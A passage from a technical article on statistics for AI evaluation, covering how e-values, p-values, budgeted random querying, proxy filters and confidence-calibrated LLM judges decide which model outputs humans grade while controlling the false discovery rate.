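| 6 | 125 | 0.996 | 0.0003 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the model fails 2% of the time in 980 scenarios and 30% of the time in the other 20. The judge has the same error rates as in the earlier examples, and its errors are independent. The e-value version queries about 24 scenarios on average, or about 470 of the 20,000 outputs. These include about 15 of the 20 bad scenarios, so graders never see the other five. The p-value version queries about 729 scenarios, or nearly 14,600 outputs, including almost all of the 20 bad scenarios.

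Raising $\gamma$ has a limited effect on the query rate of the p-value version, which averages $1-\gamma\bar{Q}$, where $\bar{Q}$ is the average of $Q$. Even if the judge's guesses behave like real p-values, spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, their average is 0.5, so more than half of the null scenarios still go to graders at any $\gamma$. The evaluator can set $Q = 1$ wherever the judge sees little evidence, because $Q$ does not have to be valid. This lowers the query rate for those scenarios to $1-\gamma$, the minimum possible.

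Reducing the minimum query rate to 10% requires $\gamma$ = 0.9, which multiplies every human p-value by 10. Reducing it to 1% requires $\gamma$ = 0.99, which multiplies them by 100. With 20 graded outputs per scenario, a lone discovery among 1,000 scenarios takes seven failures at $\gamma$ = 0.5, eight at 0.9 and nine at 0.99. The extra failures make moderate failure rates harder to detect. In a scenario with a true failure rate of 30%, the chance of reaching the required count falls from 39% at $\gamma$ = 0.5 to 23% at 0.9 and 11% at 0.99.

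Kuang and colleagues show that the p-value version is one member of a larger family that allows lower query probabilities. But any scenario with a query probability at or below $1-\beta$ has a p-value of 1, which is no evidence, if nobody grades it. They also prove that if a rule's query probability varies from case to case and is ever this low, some other rule always gives a p-value at least as small, and sometimes smaller, under arbitrary dependence.

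But that result doesn't account for the effort of grading. By the same standard, one could improve Xu and colleagues' rule by always querying scenarios with $Q$ = 1, which an evaluator with limited grading time would skip first. An evaluator who wants to avoid most of the grading should probably use the e-value version, or accept p-values of 1 for most scenarios.

### Getting more evidence from the same grades

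The theorem on e-values also shows how to improve the active e-value without any extra grading. For a given query rule and a given $\beta$, the largest valid reports are

$$\frac{\beta}{1-h(F)} \ \text{ without a query}, \qquad \frac{1-\beta}{h(F)}\,E \ \text{ after a query}.$$

Dividing by the query probability $h$ compensates for the times the same scenario would have gone ungraded. With the original query rule and $\beta = \gamma$, the evaluator still reports $F$ when it doesn't query, provided $F$ is at least $\gamma$. When it does query, it reports $(1-\gamma)E/h$ instead of $(1-\gamma)E$, so Kuang and colleagues obtain an e-value that is never smaller than the original.

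A later version of the paper by Xu and colleagues includes a "boosted" e-value that makes the same correction. The two e-values differ only when $F$ is below $\gamma$, in which case one equals $\gamma$ and the other equals $F$. Such small values can't produce a discovery under e-BH, whose thresholds are all above 1.

An evaluator need not set $\beta$ equal to the $\gamma$ in the query rule. Setting $\beta$ = 0 means reporting $E/h$ after a query and zero otherwise. The table compares the reports after a query with $\gamma$ = 0.5.

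| Judge's guess F | Query probability | Original | Boosted (β = 0.5) | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.5E | 3E | 6E |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5E | 0.67E | 1.33E |
| 200 | 0.9975 | 0.5E | 0.501E | 1.003E |

Another advantage of setting $\beta$ to zero in AI evaluation is that people will have read the outputs behind every reported failure. With any positive $\beta$, the final list of failures can include a scenario that nobody graded, because the coin flip ruled out a query when $F$ was high. This is rare. If a discovery requires an e-value of at least 10, the chance that a given scenario qualifies without a query is at most 5% at $\gamma$ = 0.5, and for a threshold of 10,000 it is at most 1 in 20,000. But a developer accused of a failure could reasonably ask who had read the outputs. The evaluator gives up very little by setting $\beta$ to zero, since an unqueried scenario seldom has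 a high enough $F$ to count.

If the evaluator reports zero for every unqueried scenario, the reports can be valid without random querying. Xu and colleagues also describe a filter that works this way. The evaluator grades the scenarios the judge ranks highest, reports $E$ for those and reports zero for the others. Each report is valid because it is never larger than the $E$ that grading would have produced.

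Random querying is useful for scenarios that the judge ranks low, which nobody reads under the filter. The evaluator could query each of them with 5% probability and, with $\beta$ = 0, multiply the human e-value by 20 for each one queried. Seven failures in 20 would then give an e-value of 48,000 instead of 2,400, enough for a lone discovery. The original query rule loses this advantage for every scenario with $F$ at or below $\gamma$, so an evaluator who suspects that the judge has blind spots should replace it with a rule whose query probability never drops to zero.

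### Setting γ

In the original e-value version, a larger $\gamma$ means fewer queries and a heavier discount on the human result. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the multiplier on $E$ from 0.9 to 0.1. The same change barely affects the query probability when the judge is confident. For $F$ = 200, the probability falls only from 0.9995 to 0.9955, compared with 0.95 to 0.55 for $F$ = 2 and 0.75 to zero for $F$ = 0.4.

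An evaluator with plenty of data could choose the $\gamma$ that maximises the expected logarithm of $\tilde{E}$, a common measure of how quickly evidence grows, subject to a limit on the expected share of scenarios queried. This requires a pilot sample of scenarios with both judge scores and human grades, which adds to the human grading needed. Xu and colleagues simulated 5,000 hypotheses with an informative proxy and chose $\gamma$ this way, with no limit on queries. With a pilot of 200, total queries, including the pilot, were 79% of the number of hypotheses. With a pilot of 1,000, they were 96%, and power was practically the same.

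When there is too little data for this, they recommend working backwards from a grading budget. Suppose the evaluator can afford to grade a share $B$ of the scenarios. For scenario $i$, the evaluator looks at the judge's guesses for all the other scenarios and picks a $\gamma_i$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \left(1 - \frac{\gamma_i}{F_j}\right)_+ \le B.$$

This needs no pilot grades. The evaluator leaves out scenario $i$'s own guess because the proof treats $\gamma_i$ as a constant. If $\gamma_i$ could depend on $F_i$, it might be 0.9 when the human evidence is likely to be weak and 0.1 when it is likely to be strong. The two parts of the allowance could then total as much as 1.8 instead of 1.

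Leaving out one scenario solves the problem only if the scenarios are independent, since otherwise the other guesses could also carry information about $E_i$. For scenarios that share prompts or outputs, the evaluator can fix $\gamma$ in advance, for example using judge scores from an earlier, separate batch.

Adjusting $\gamma$ alone cannot meet every budget. Suppose the evaluator in the running example calculates $F$ against a failure rate of 20% instead of 50%. This guess is more sensitive and exceeds 0.5 as soon as the judge flags two outputs. At $\gamma$ = 0.5, the expected number of queries rises from 24 to about 221. A budget of 150 scenarios requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.7. Even at $\gamma$ = 1, where the original version gives the human result no weight, the rule still queries about 130 scenarios on average, which exceeds a budget of 100.

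The evaluator can solve this by lowering $F$ itself, because the judge's guess does not have to use the same formula as the human e-value. The evaluator can calculate $F$ against 50%, to save grading, and $E$ against 20%, to detect moderate failures. Dividing every $F$ by a constant chosen in advance would also work.

All these budgets are averages. Each scenario has its own random draw, so the actual number of queries varies from run to run. Kuang and colleagues show how to link the draws so that the total is fixed.

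### What the evaluator still has to get right

The method assumes nothing about the judge, but it does have requirements for the evaluator. The first is a valid statistic from the human grades. Xu and colleagues prove that if $P$ is only approximately valid, so that the chance of $P \le s$ under the null hypothesis can reach $s + \varepsilon$, the active p-value's error rate exceeds the promised rate by at most $\varepsilon$. Random querying doesn't make this error worse, but it doesn't correct it either. Graders may still stop early in a queried scenario if $E$ comes from an e-process and the decision to stop meets the conditions described earlier.

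The evaluator also has to use a fresh coin toss and accept its result. Suppose $F$ = 200 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, and the evaluator tries to save money by tossing a second time whenever the first toss results in a query. The chance of no query roughly doubles, from 0.25% to 0.5%. Unqueried outcomes then contribute about 1 instead of 0.5 to the expected value of the report, which can approach 1.5. Rerunning the whole procedure with new random numbers until the list looks right causes the same kind of problem. Publishing the random seed before the judge scores anything would let outsiders check that this did not happen. Even honest evaluators with identical data can get different lists, which is a disadvantage if the results have to be reproducible.

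Finally, the evaluator must fix the query probability and both possible reports before grading starts. An evaluator who grades a scenario, finds few failures and then reports $F$ because it is larger has no guarantee. If graders run out of time before they reach a queried scenario, the evaluator should report an e-value of 0 or a p-value of 1. This is always allowed because it can only weaken the evidence.

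These rules allow the judge's guess to change at any time before the coin toss. Xu and colleagues describe an interactive version for e-values in which the evaluator handles scenarios one at a time and revises the remaining guesses after each set of human grades. For instance, if graders keep rejecting the judge's flags on fictional violence, the evaluator can rewrite the judge's prompt and rescore every scenario whose coin hasn't been tossed yet.

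Another version refines the guess in stages. A cheap judge might score all 1,000 scenarios and a more expensive one rescore the doubtful cases. A rule based on the scores so far would determine when to stop. The evaluator then tosses one new coin using the final guess. Both versions are valid because the basic method's proof places no restriction on where $F$ comes from.

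## Keeping to a fixed grading budget

Graders have a fixed number of hours, but selecting scenarios by independent coin tosses makes their workload vary. Suppose the evaluator queries each of the 1,000 scenarios with probability 0.1. The expected number of queries is 100 scenarios, or 2,000 outputs, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 scenarios. The actual number will exceed 100 nearly half the time, and anything from 81 to 119 scenarios is quite possible, so the workload could differ by 760 outputs. If the query probabilities come from the judge's scores, even the expected number is unknown until the judge has finished, and it will be higher if the judge flags too much.

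The evaluator can keep to a fixed budget by dropping random selection and grading a set number of scenarios from the top of the judge's ranking. The evaluator can also keep random selection but make the draws depend on one another, so that the total always equals the budget.

### Grading the judge's top 100

The procedure without a coin is the filter mentioned in the last section, which Xu and colleagues call the proxy filter. With a budget of 100 scenarios, it works as follows:

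1. The judge scores all 1,000 scenarios.
2. The evaluator selects 100 of them by any rule based on the scores, such as taking the 100 largest values of $F$.
3. People grade the outputs in those scenarios, and the evaluator calculates $E$ for each scenario.
4. The evaluator sets the e-values of the other 900 scenarios to zero.
5. The evaluator runs e-BH on all 1,000 e-values.

These e-values are valid because none is larger than $E$, however the judge ranks the scenarios. Even if the judge predicted every human grade perfectly, it could only select the largest e-values, which e-BH would have received anyway if people had graded everything. The active e-value needs a coin flip because it is sometimes set to the judge's own guess, which may be far too high. The filter never uses that guess as an e-value, so it doesn't need a coin flip.

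Selecting only the top 100 scenarios makes the 1,000 e-values dependent, since each one that enters pushes another out. This is harmless because e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values. The filter also has a p-value version, with a weaker FDR guarantee.

The evaluator must still run e-BH with K = 1,000, not K = 100. Suppose the null hypothesis is true in all 1,000 scenarios, and each e-value is independently 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise zero. These are valid e-values, and in 63% of runs at least one of them will be 1,000. A good judge will put that scenario in the top 100. At $\alpha$ = 0.1 and K = 100, a lone discovery requires an e-value of 1,000, so the evaluator would make a false claim in 63% of runs. With K = 1,000, any discovery would require at least ten such e-values at once, which practically never happens.

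Graders can choose when to stop. They can work down the judge's ranking until their time runs out or the list of discoveries is long enough, because every ungraded scenario still counts as zero.

An evaluator could go further and decide after each grade what people should read next. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that allocates a sampling budget this way. For each hypothesis, the algorithm tracks the average growth of the log e-value per observation. It then draws a random number around each average, with a spread that reflects the remaining uncertainty, and samples the hypothesis with the highest draw. It skips hypotheses that e-BH has already rejected, so later data never remove a discovery.

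However, Lin and colleagues do not use an automated judge, and their algorithm starts by taking one observation for every hypothesis. With 1,000 scenarios and a budget of 2,000 grades, that would use half the budget before any scenario received a second grade.

In the earlier example, the model fails 2% of the time in 980 scenarios and 30% of the time in the other 20. With the same judge and a budget of 100 scenarios, the plain filter gives graders 18 or 19 of the 20 bad scenarios on average, and e-BH at $\alpha$ = 0.1 finds about 7.8 of them. It would find practically the same number if graders read all 20,000 outputs. The bad scenarios outside the top 100 happened to have few failures among their 20 outputs, so their e-values would have been too small for e-BH to select them.

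This result depends on the judge making independent errors and having no blind spots.

### Random selection with an exact total

Kuang and colleagues fix the total number of scenarios graded while still giving low-ranked ones a positive chance of being graded. They choose query probabilities $h_1, \dots, h_K$ that add up to the budget. The reports are the same as in the last section, $\beta/(1-h_i)$ for an unqueried scenario and $(1-\beta)E_i/h_i$ for a queried one.

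Each probability depends on the whole set of scores, since raising one means lowering others. To see why this is safe, average the report over the random draw alone, holding the judge's scores and the human result fixed. For any $h_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$(1-h_i)\,\frac{\beta}{1-h_i} + h_i\,\frac{1-\beta}{h_i}\,E_i = \beta + (1-\beta)\,E_i.$$

The query probability cancels out. Under the null hypothesis, the right-hand side has an expected value of at most 1, so the report is valid no matter how the evaluator chose $h_i$. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that scenarios are independent or leave out a scenario's own score, as it must when tuning $\gamma$. The evaluator has to fix only $\beta$ in advance.

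The filter is the special case where $\beta$ = 0, $h$ = 1 for the top 100 scenarios and $h$ = 0 for the rest. Setting $h = (1-\gamma/F)_+$ and $\beta = \gamma$ gives the improved version of Xu and colleagues' active e-value described in the last section.

#### One random number for all the draws

To fix the total, Kuang and colleagues make every decision from a single number $U$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Imagine laying the query probabilities end to end on a ruler. If they add up to 100, the ruler is 100 units long. The evaluator makes a mark at $U$ and another at every whole unit after it, so there are always exactly 100 marks, and queries each scenario whose stretch of the ruler contains one. A stretch of length $h$ contains a mark with probability $h$. If $S_i$ is the sum of the first $i$ probabilities, with $S_0 = 0$, the rule is

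$$C_i = \lfloor S_i - U \rfloor - \lfloor S_{i-1} - U \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and $C_i$ = 1 means a query.

For example, if five scenarios have probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the budget is two. Their stretches end at 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. If $U$ = 0.4, the marks fall at 0.4 and 1.4, so graders read scenarios 1 and 2. If $U$ = 0.95, the marks fall at 0.95 and 1.95, so graders read scenarios 2 and 5.

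The draws are now strongly dependent. In this example, graders can never read scenarios 3 and 4 in the same run. Each e-value is still valid because its validity depends only on its own scenario's probability, and e-BH allows any dependence between the e-values. But if similar scenarios sit next to each other on the list, graders may read only one from each group in a run. Shuffling the list before drawing $U$ avoids this.

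The budget counts queries, and each query uses the same amount of it. A budget of 100 scenarios equals 2,000 outputs only if every scenario has 20 outputs and graders read them all.

#### Turning scores into probabilities

Kuang and colleagues give each scenario a utility $u_i$, a number that is larger the more worthwhile the query looks, and divide the budget $B$ (now a number of queries) in proportion:

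$$h_i = B\,\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The default utility for a proxy e-value is $F$ itself. For a proxy p-value it is $1/(Q+\epsilon)$, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. If a few scenarios have huge utilities, the formula can produce probabilities above 1. In that case, the algorithm replaces each utility $u_i$ with $\log(1+u_i^{1/k})$, starting at $k = 1$ and repeating with larger $k$ until no probability exceeds 1.

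This default works badly in the running example, where $F$ ranges from 0.000003 to the millions. Bringing every probability below 1 takes three rounds of compression, and by then the largest is only about one third. A scenario with no flags still has a probability of about 5%. Graders would read about six of the 20 bad scenarios, compared with 18 or 19 under the filter. An evaluator with such extreme scores should choose a utility with a narrower range or assign the probabilities by hand.

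When scenarios arrive one at a time, a variant of the method sets each scenario's query probability from the remaining budget, the scenario's utility and how far querying is behind schedule. Suppose an evaluator has planned 100 queries for 1,000 scenarios and has 50 left after 600 scenarios. The baseline probability for the next scenario is 50/400, or 0.125. If its utility is twice the average so far, the probability doubles to 0.25. Because the evaluator has made ten fewer queries than planned by this point, a further factor raises the probability to about 0.31, at one possible setting. Once the budget runs out, the probability is zero, so the evaluator can't exceed the budget but may have queries left over at the end.

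### Where to spend 100 queries

Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1, any two ways of dividing a budget will each produce the larger e-value in some cases. The choice therefore depends on how much the evaluator trusts the judge's ranking. The table compares several ways to divide 100 queries in the running example at $\alpha$ = 0.1, with e-values against a failure rate of 50%.

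| Division of 100 queries | β | Multiplier on E, top-ranked | Multiplier on E, others | Bad scenarios found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for certain (filter) | 0 | 1 | never queried | 7.8 |
| h = 0.1 for all 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| h = 0.9 for the top 100, 10 queries over the other 900 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 45 | 5.7 |
| Same as above | 0 | 1.11 | 90 | 7.0 |
| Top 70 for certain, 30 queries over the other 930 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 7.8 |

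Ignoring the judge and querying every scenario with probability 0.1 multiplies the human evidence by 0.5/0.1 = 5. But graders then read only two of the 20 bad scenarios on average, and a larger multiplier can't make up for missing the other 18.

Concentrating queries on the 100 scenarios that the judge flags most often is much better. With $h$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.5, each flagged scenario has a multiplier of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The other 900 scenarios share ten queries, so each has a query probability of 1 in 90 and a multiplier of 45. On a flagged scenario, seven failures in 20 give an e-value of about 2,400, but the multiplier reduces it to about 1,300, which counts only if at least eight scenarios qualify together. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes most of this loss.

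In return for the discount, setting $\beta$ = 0.5 gives every unqueried scenario a positive e-value, which is 5 if the scenario is flagged and 0.51 otherwise. Both values are too small to be useful here, because with $\alpha$ = 0.1, each scenario needs an e-value of at least 100 even when the list has 100 discoveries.

The filter does at least as well as any other row because this judge has no blind spots. Suppose we replace 50 harmless scenarios near the bottom of the ranking with 50 in a language the judge can't read, where half of the outputs fail and the judge flags none of them. The filter will never find any of these 50. Ten random queries among the bottom 900 scenarios have a 44% chance of hitting at least one, and when they do, the multiplier of 45 nearly always makes the evidence strong enough for a discovery. Grading the top 70 for certain and spreading 30 queries over the rest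 raises the chance of a hit to about 81%. This change loses almost no discoveries in this example, because the scenarios ranked 71 to 100 almost never contained enough failures to count as one.

Random selection can also help when the human evidence falls just short of the threshold for a single discovery, as with seven failures in the only bad scenario. Without it, the filter can't report that scenario, even if it ranks first. If the evaluator queries the scenario with probability 0.2 and $\beta$ = 0, the multiplier of 5 lifts the e-value above the threshold, so the scenario has a one in five chance of being reported. Eight failures would qualify without a multiplier, so querying at random would only risk missing the scenario.

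For an evaluator who mainly wants to find failures and has checked the judge on similar material, the filter is the simplest choice. If the judge may miss some kinds of failure, it seems wise to reserve part of the budget for grading a random sample of the scenarios it ranks low. Neither method protects against a judge that ranks harmless scenarios highest. Xu and colleagues warn that a misleading proxy can do worse than random querying with the same expected budget.

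### Tests of the budgeted method

Kuang and colleagues simulated 10,000 hypotheses with a budget of 500 queries. They compared full querying, random querying, Xu and colleagues' rule with independent coin tosses, and a hybrid that forces Xu's rule to meet the budget. The null hypothesis was false in 5% to 30% of cases, depending on the run. The proxy e-values were random whole numbers that averaged 1 where the null was true and more where it was false.

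All the methods kept the FDR below the target of 10%. Xu's rule used 7 to 8 times the budget with e-values and 4 to 5 times with p-values. Xu's rule and full querying found more real effects in total, but the budgeted method found the most per query. The hybrid stayed within the budget and was about as efficient as Xu's original rule.

Chance variation in the coin tosses explains very little of this overshoot, because with thousands of tosses the total varies by only a percent or so. The rule overshot because it did not aim at 500 queries, since Kuang and colleagues ran it with $\gamma$ = 0.5 throughout. Tuning $\gamma$ would have reduced the overshoot but not removed it. Even at $\gamma$ = 1, these proxies would send well over 1,000 hypotheses for testing.

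The efficiency of the budgeted method fell as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Kuang and colleagues still recommend 0.5 as a default, because no value is best in every setting. An evaluator who wants a person to have read every reported failure has another reason to choose a lower value. In other simulations, the method became less efficient as the proxy became noisier, but it remained more efficient than the other methods that kept to the budget.

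These comparisons leave out the proxy filter, the obvious alternative when the budget is fixed. The random baseline picks its 500 hypotheses without looking at the proxy, so beating it shows only that the proxy contains useful information. Xu and colleagues' simulations at matched budgets also use random querying as the comparison. We therefore still don't know, outside worked examples like the one above, whether random selection guided by a judge finds more than grading the judge's top picks.

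Kuang and colleagues also tried the method on two medical datasets. The larger was a genome study of 9,567,070 single-letter variations in DNA. They used the method to look for variations associated with heart attacks, with p-values from a separate study of high blood pressure to guide its queries. Both sets of p-values already existed, so the researchers could hide the heart attack results, reveal each one only when the method queried it, and compare the method's discoveries with those from the full data. At every budget, the method recovered more of the full-data discoveries per query than random querying or Xu's rule. One of its top results lies in a region of the genome that many earlier studies had linked to heart disease.

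The other dataset covered 1,700 heart attack patients, 500 of whom formed the test set. For each of these 500, the null hypothesis was that the patient would survive their hospital stay. The full p-value came from comparing the patient's predicted chance of survival with the predictions for 400 known survivors. It required knowing whether the patient had chronic heart failure, a diagnosis that is costly to obtain and may involve an ultrasound scan of the heart. For the proxy p-value, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, guessed the missing diagnosis from the rest of the patient's record. With a budget of 100 full p-values, the method again made the most discoveries per query, while Xu's rule and full testing made more discoveries in total but used many more queries.

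In this test, the language model Gemini filled in a gap in a medical record, the expensive step was a diagnosis rather than human grading of AI outputs, and the final decisions concerned patients. The study shows that a language model's guesses can be useful for allocating a budget, but not how well a judge's scores would predict what human graders find in a scenario.

### Has anyone used this for human grading?

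As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used an automated judge to choose which AI outputs people grade and then produced a list of failures with a controlled FDR. Xu and colleagues tested their methods on simulations and on a gene-editing experiment, where the slow step was a calculation that took about 34 seconds per hypothesis, compared with 0.0046 seconds for the faster version. The applications they propose include drug trials and brain imaging, but not grading AI outputs.

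Several studies have some of the necessary parts. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used real human ratings to find which of 140 jokes had a negative average rating. At the same budget, their method found more of these jokes than either uniform sampling or always sampling the joke with the largest e-value. But people had rated the jokes long before the experiment, and no judge guided the sampling. Another experiment looked for watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in text from a language model. Its evidence came from a calculation on each word or word fragment, so it used no human graders.

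*Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines human labels with an imperfect language-model judge, but it tests a single hypothesis about a model's overall failure rate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) is closer because it uses a budget. A second language model, with either 7 or 70 billion parameters, helps choose which test items to label. However, the method estimates the tested model's overall error and does not identify which scenarios contain failures. The self-assessment system for Claude described in the opening section uses automated scores to prioritise human review, but it is designed to find misuse, not to make claims with a controlled FDR.

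Researchers could first test the filter without any new grading. They could take a dataset in which people have already graded every output, hide the grades and reveal only those each method requests, as Kuang and colleagues did with the genome data. They could then compare the filter with random selection at the same budget and count the failures each one misses. A single live run can't provide this comparison. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* points out that evaluators in practice usually run such a method only once, without knowing the true answer.

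## Trusting the judge where it has been checked against humans

Selective judging lets many of the judge's verdicts stand without any human reading, whereas the methods described so far mainly use the judge to help decide which outputs people read. People first grade a random sample of outputs, called the calibration sample, and the evaluator compares their grades with the judge's verdicts. The judge then decides every new case where its confidence is high enough, and people grade the rest. The share of cases the judge decides is called its coverage.

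The strongest argument for this approach is that most outputs then need no human grading. Suppose the judge from the opening example scores all 20,000 outputs, 2% of which are bad. It clears about 18,660, roughly 40 of them wrongly, and flags 1,340. If the evaluator could rely on the clearances, people would have to read only the flagged outputs and a calibration sample of about 250, or 8% of the total. However, it is hard to establish from a few hundred grades that the clearances are reliable enough.

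### A threshold on the judge's confidence

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out a way to do this for pairwise comparisons, in which a judge predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. The same method works for pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge attaches a confidence $c(x)$ between 0 and 1 to its verdict on each case $x$, and the evaluator accepts the verdict if $c(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$. The aim is to choose $\lambda$ so that

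$$\Pr\big(\text{judge disagrees with human} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \le \alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the selective error rate. Because the calibration sample could understate this rate by chance, the evaluator also sets a small allowed probability $\delta$ that the chosen threshold misses the target.

Suppose $n$ calibration cases pass the threshold and the judge disagrees with the human grade on $d$ of them. If the true selective error rate is $R$, then $d$ has a binomial distribution, like the number of failures in a scenario. The upper bound on $R$ is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

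$$\hat{R}^+ = \sup\big\{R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le d) \ge \delta\big\}.$$

The threshold passes if $\hat{R}^+$ is at most $\alpha$. With no disagreements, the binomial probability is $(1-R)^n$, so the evaluator needs enough cases to make $(1-\alpha)^n$ no larger than $\delta$. At 90% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.1), 45 cases are enough for an error bound of 5%, since $0.95^{45}$ is 0.099, and 230 cases are enough for a bound of 1%. Each disagreement increases the number of cases needed.

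| Disagreements found | Cases needed for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |

These numbers include only the cases that pass the confidence threshold. If half of all cases pass, a random sample has to be about twice as large.

In the example with 20,000 outputs, a random sample of 250 includes about 233 that the judge clears. About 0.2% of the judge's clearances are wrong, so people who grade 230 cleared outputs have a 61% chance of finding no errors, in which case the evaluator can claim an error rate below 1%. If they find an error, the evaluator can't just keep grading until the sample reaches 388. The binomial bound requires a sample size chosen in advance, for the same reason that the binomial p-value does.

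### Searching for the threshold

Evaluators rarely know in advance which threshold will work. Trying many and keeping any that passes would be unsafe, since each bad threshold has its own chance of passing by luck. Jung and colleagues use a procedure called fixed-sequence testing:

1. List the thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. Calculate $\hat{R}^+$ for the strictest.
3. If it is at most $\alpha$, move to the next threshold. Otherwise stop.
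4. Use the last threshold that passed.

This does not lower the confidence level, however long the list is. To end up with a bad threshold, the evaluator would have to accept the earliest bad threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

The list should start at a threshold that a reasonable number of cases will pass. If only ten calibration cases have a confidence above 0.999, the upper bound is 21% even with no disagreements, and the search stops at the first threshold.

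Coverage depends on how well the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that the probability GPT-4-turbo assigned to its answer and the numerical confidence it gave when prompted both overstated human agreement. They instead used a method called "simulated annotators", which prompts the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's choices, and averages its answers to get the confidence. On a set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced the average gap between confidence and human agreement from 22 percentage points to 9.5.

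### A cascade of judges

The evaluator can save money by starting with a cheap judge and passing only the cases it is unsure about to the next judge. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge in turn on the cases that earlier judges declined. With three judges, each gets a third of $\delta$. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it meets the target if every judge does. Splitting $\delta$ means more grading, because for a 5% bound at 90% confidence overall, each of the three judges needs 67 cases without a disagreement, instead of the 45 that a single judge would need.

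One study tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade decided 55.7% of the comparisons on average and met the target on held-out cases in 90.8% of runs. Simpler methods were much less reliable.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
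|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4-turbo verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Accept if GPT-4-turbo's own probability is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Choose the GPT-4-turbo threshold that reached 90% in calibration, with no upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows what the binomial bound contributes. Without it, the evaluator had similar coverage but missed the target more often than not.

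Even so, people would have had to grade 44% of the comparisons, and up to one in ten of the accepted verdicts could be wrong. The comparisons left for people are also harder than average. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82% where it abstained. The tests used older models as judges, and a current model would probably cover more cases at the same target.

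### Few errors, but which ones?

A judge can have a low selective error rate and still be useless for finding failures. The program from the opening section that never flags anything is wrong about only 2% of outputs, so it would meet a 5% target with complete coverage.

The evaluator can avoid this by calibrating flags and clearances separately. A modest random sample contains enough clearances, but only 6.7% of outputs in this example are flagged, so a random sample needs about 670 grades to include 45 flags. That effort would be wasted anyway, because 73% of the flags are false. It makes more sense for people to read every flag and for the judge to decide only the clearances.

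The bound on the clearances is also an average over all of them. An error rate of 1% among 18,660 cleared outputs allows 187 missed failures, out of only 400 failures that the model produced. Those 187 could include all 20 outputs from each of nine scenarios. An evaluator therefore can't use a selective error rate, however low, to find which scenarios exceed a 5% failure rate.

### Conformal p-values for single outputs

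Another method gives each ungraded output its own p-value. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, use it to select outputs that are good enough to release. A cheap predictor, which could be a judge, gives every output a score $g$, with higher scores for outputs that look acceptable. People have graded $n$ calibration outputs. For a new output, the null hypothesis is that people would reject it, and the conformal p-value is

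$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of rejected calibration outputs with a score of at least } g}{n + 1}.$$

If the new output is bad and exchangeable with the calibration outputs, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of bad outputs. It is unlikely to score higher than nearly all of them, so a small p-value is evidence that the output is good. The evaluator calculates a p-value for every new output and runs BH on the results. The p-values all depend on the same calibration sample, but Gui and colleagues prove that BH still controls the FDR, here the expected share of bad outputs among those selected.

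These p-values satisfy a weaker condition than the one defined earlier. The probability that an output is bad and has $p \le t$ is at most $t$, so p-values can be small simply because bad outputs are rare. With 999 calibration outputs, 20 of them bad, no p-value can exceed 0.021. BH with $\alpha$ = 0.05 then selects every new output, which is correct because only about 2% of them are bad.

The evaluator can also use the method to find failures by taking "the output is acceptable" as the null hypothesis. The p-value is then based on how many acceptable calibration outputs looked at least as bad. The judge in the running example gives only flags, and it would wrongly flag about 49 of 999 calibration outputs, so every flagged output has a p-value of 0.05. With 67 flags among 1,000 new outputs and $\alpha$ = 0.1, this is above the BH limit of 0.0067, so the evaluator reports no failures.

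A judge with finer scores could do better, but it would still need many human grades. Suppose it ranks all 20 bad outputs above every good one. Each bad output then has a p-value of $1/(n+1)$, which must be no more than 0.002, so people have to grade 499 calibration outputs even with a perfect judge. The same 499 grades would be enough for 20,000 new outputs with 400 failures, because the BH limit depends on the share of outputs selected. The method therefore needs fewer calibration grades per output when batches are large.

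Gui and colleagues tested it on trivia answers and chest X-ray reports. A few hundred reference cases were usually enough, and the FDR stayed at or below the target. At a 5% target, the method selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Accepting answers based on the model's own estimate that they were correct did not control the FDR. However, programs rather than people graded the outputs. One counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and another compared the findings in each X-ray report with those in a radiologist's report. The results confirm the mathematics and show that the predictors were informative, but agreement with human graders on less clear-cut questions could be lower.

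### Two error rates with one name

Some papers on selective judging call the selective error rate an FDR. The two can be very different. For a batch of outputs, let $V$ be the number of wrong verdicts among the accepted ones and $A$ the number accepted. Then

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(1, A)}\right], \qquad \text{selective error rate} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{\mathbb{E}[A]}.$$

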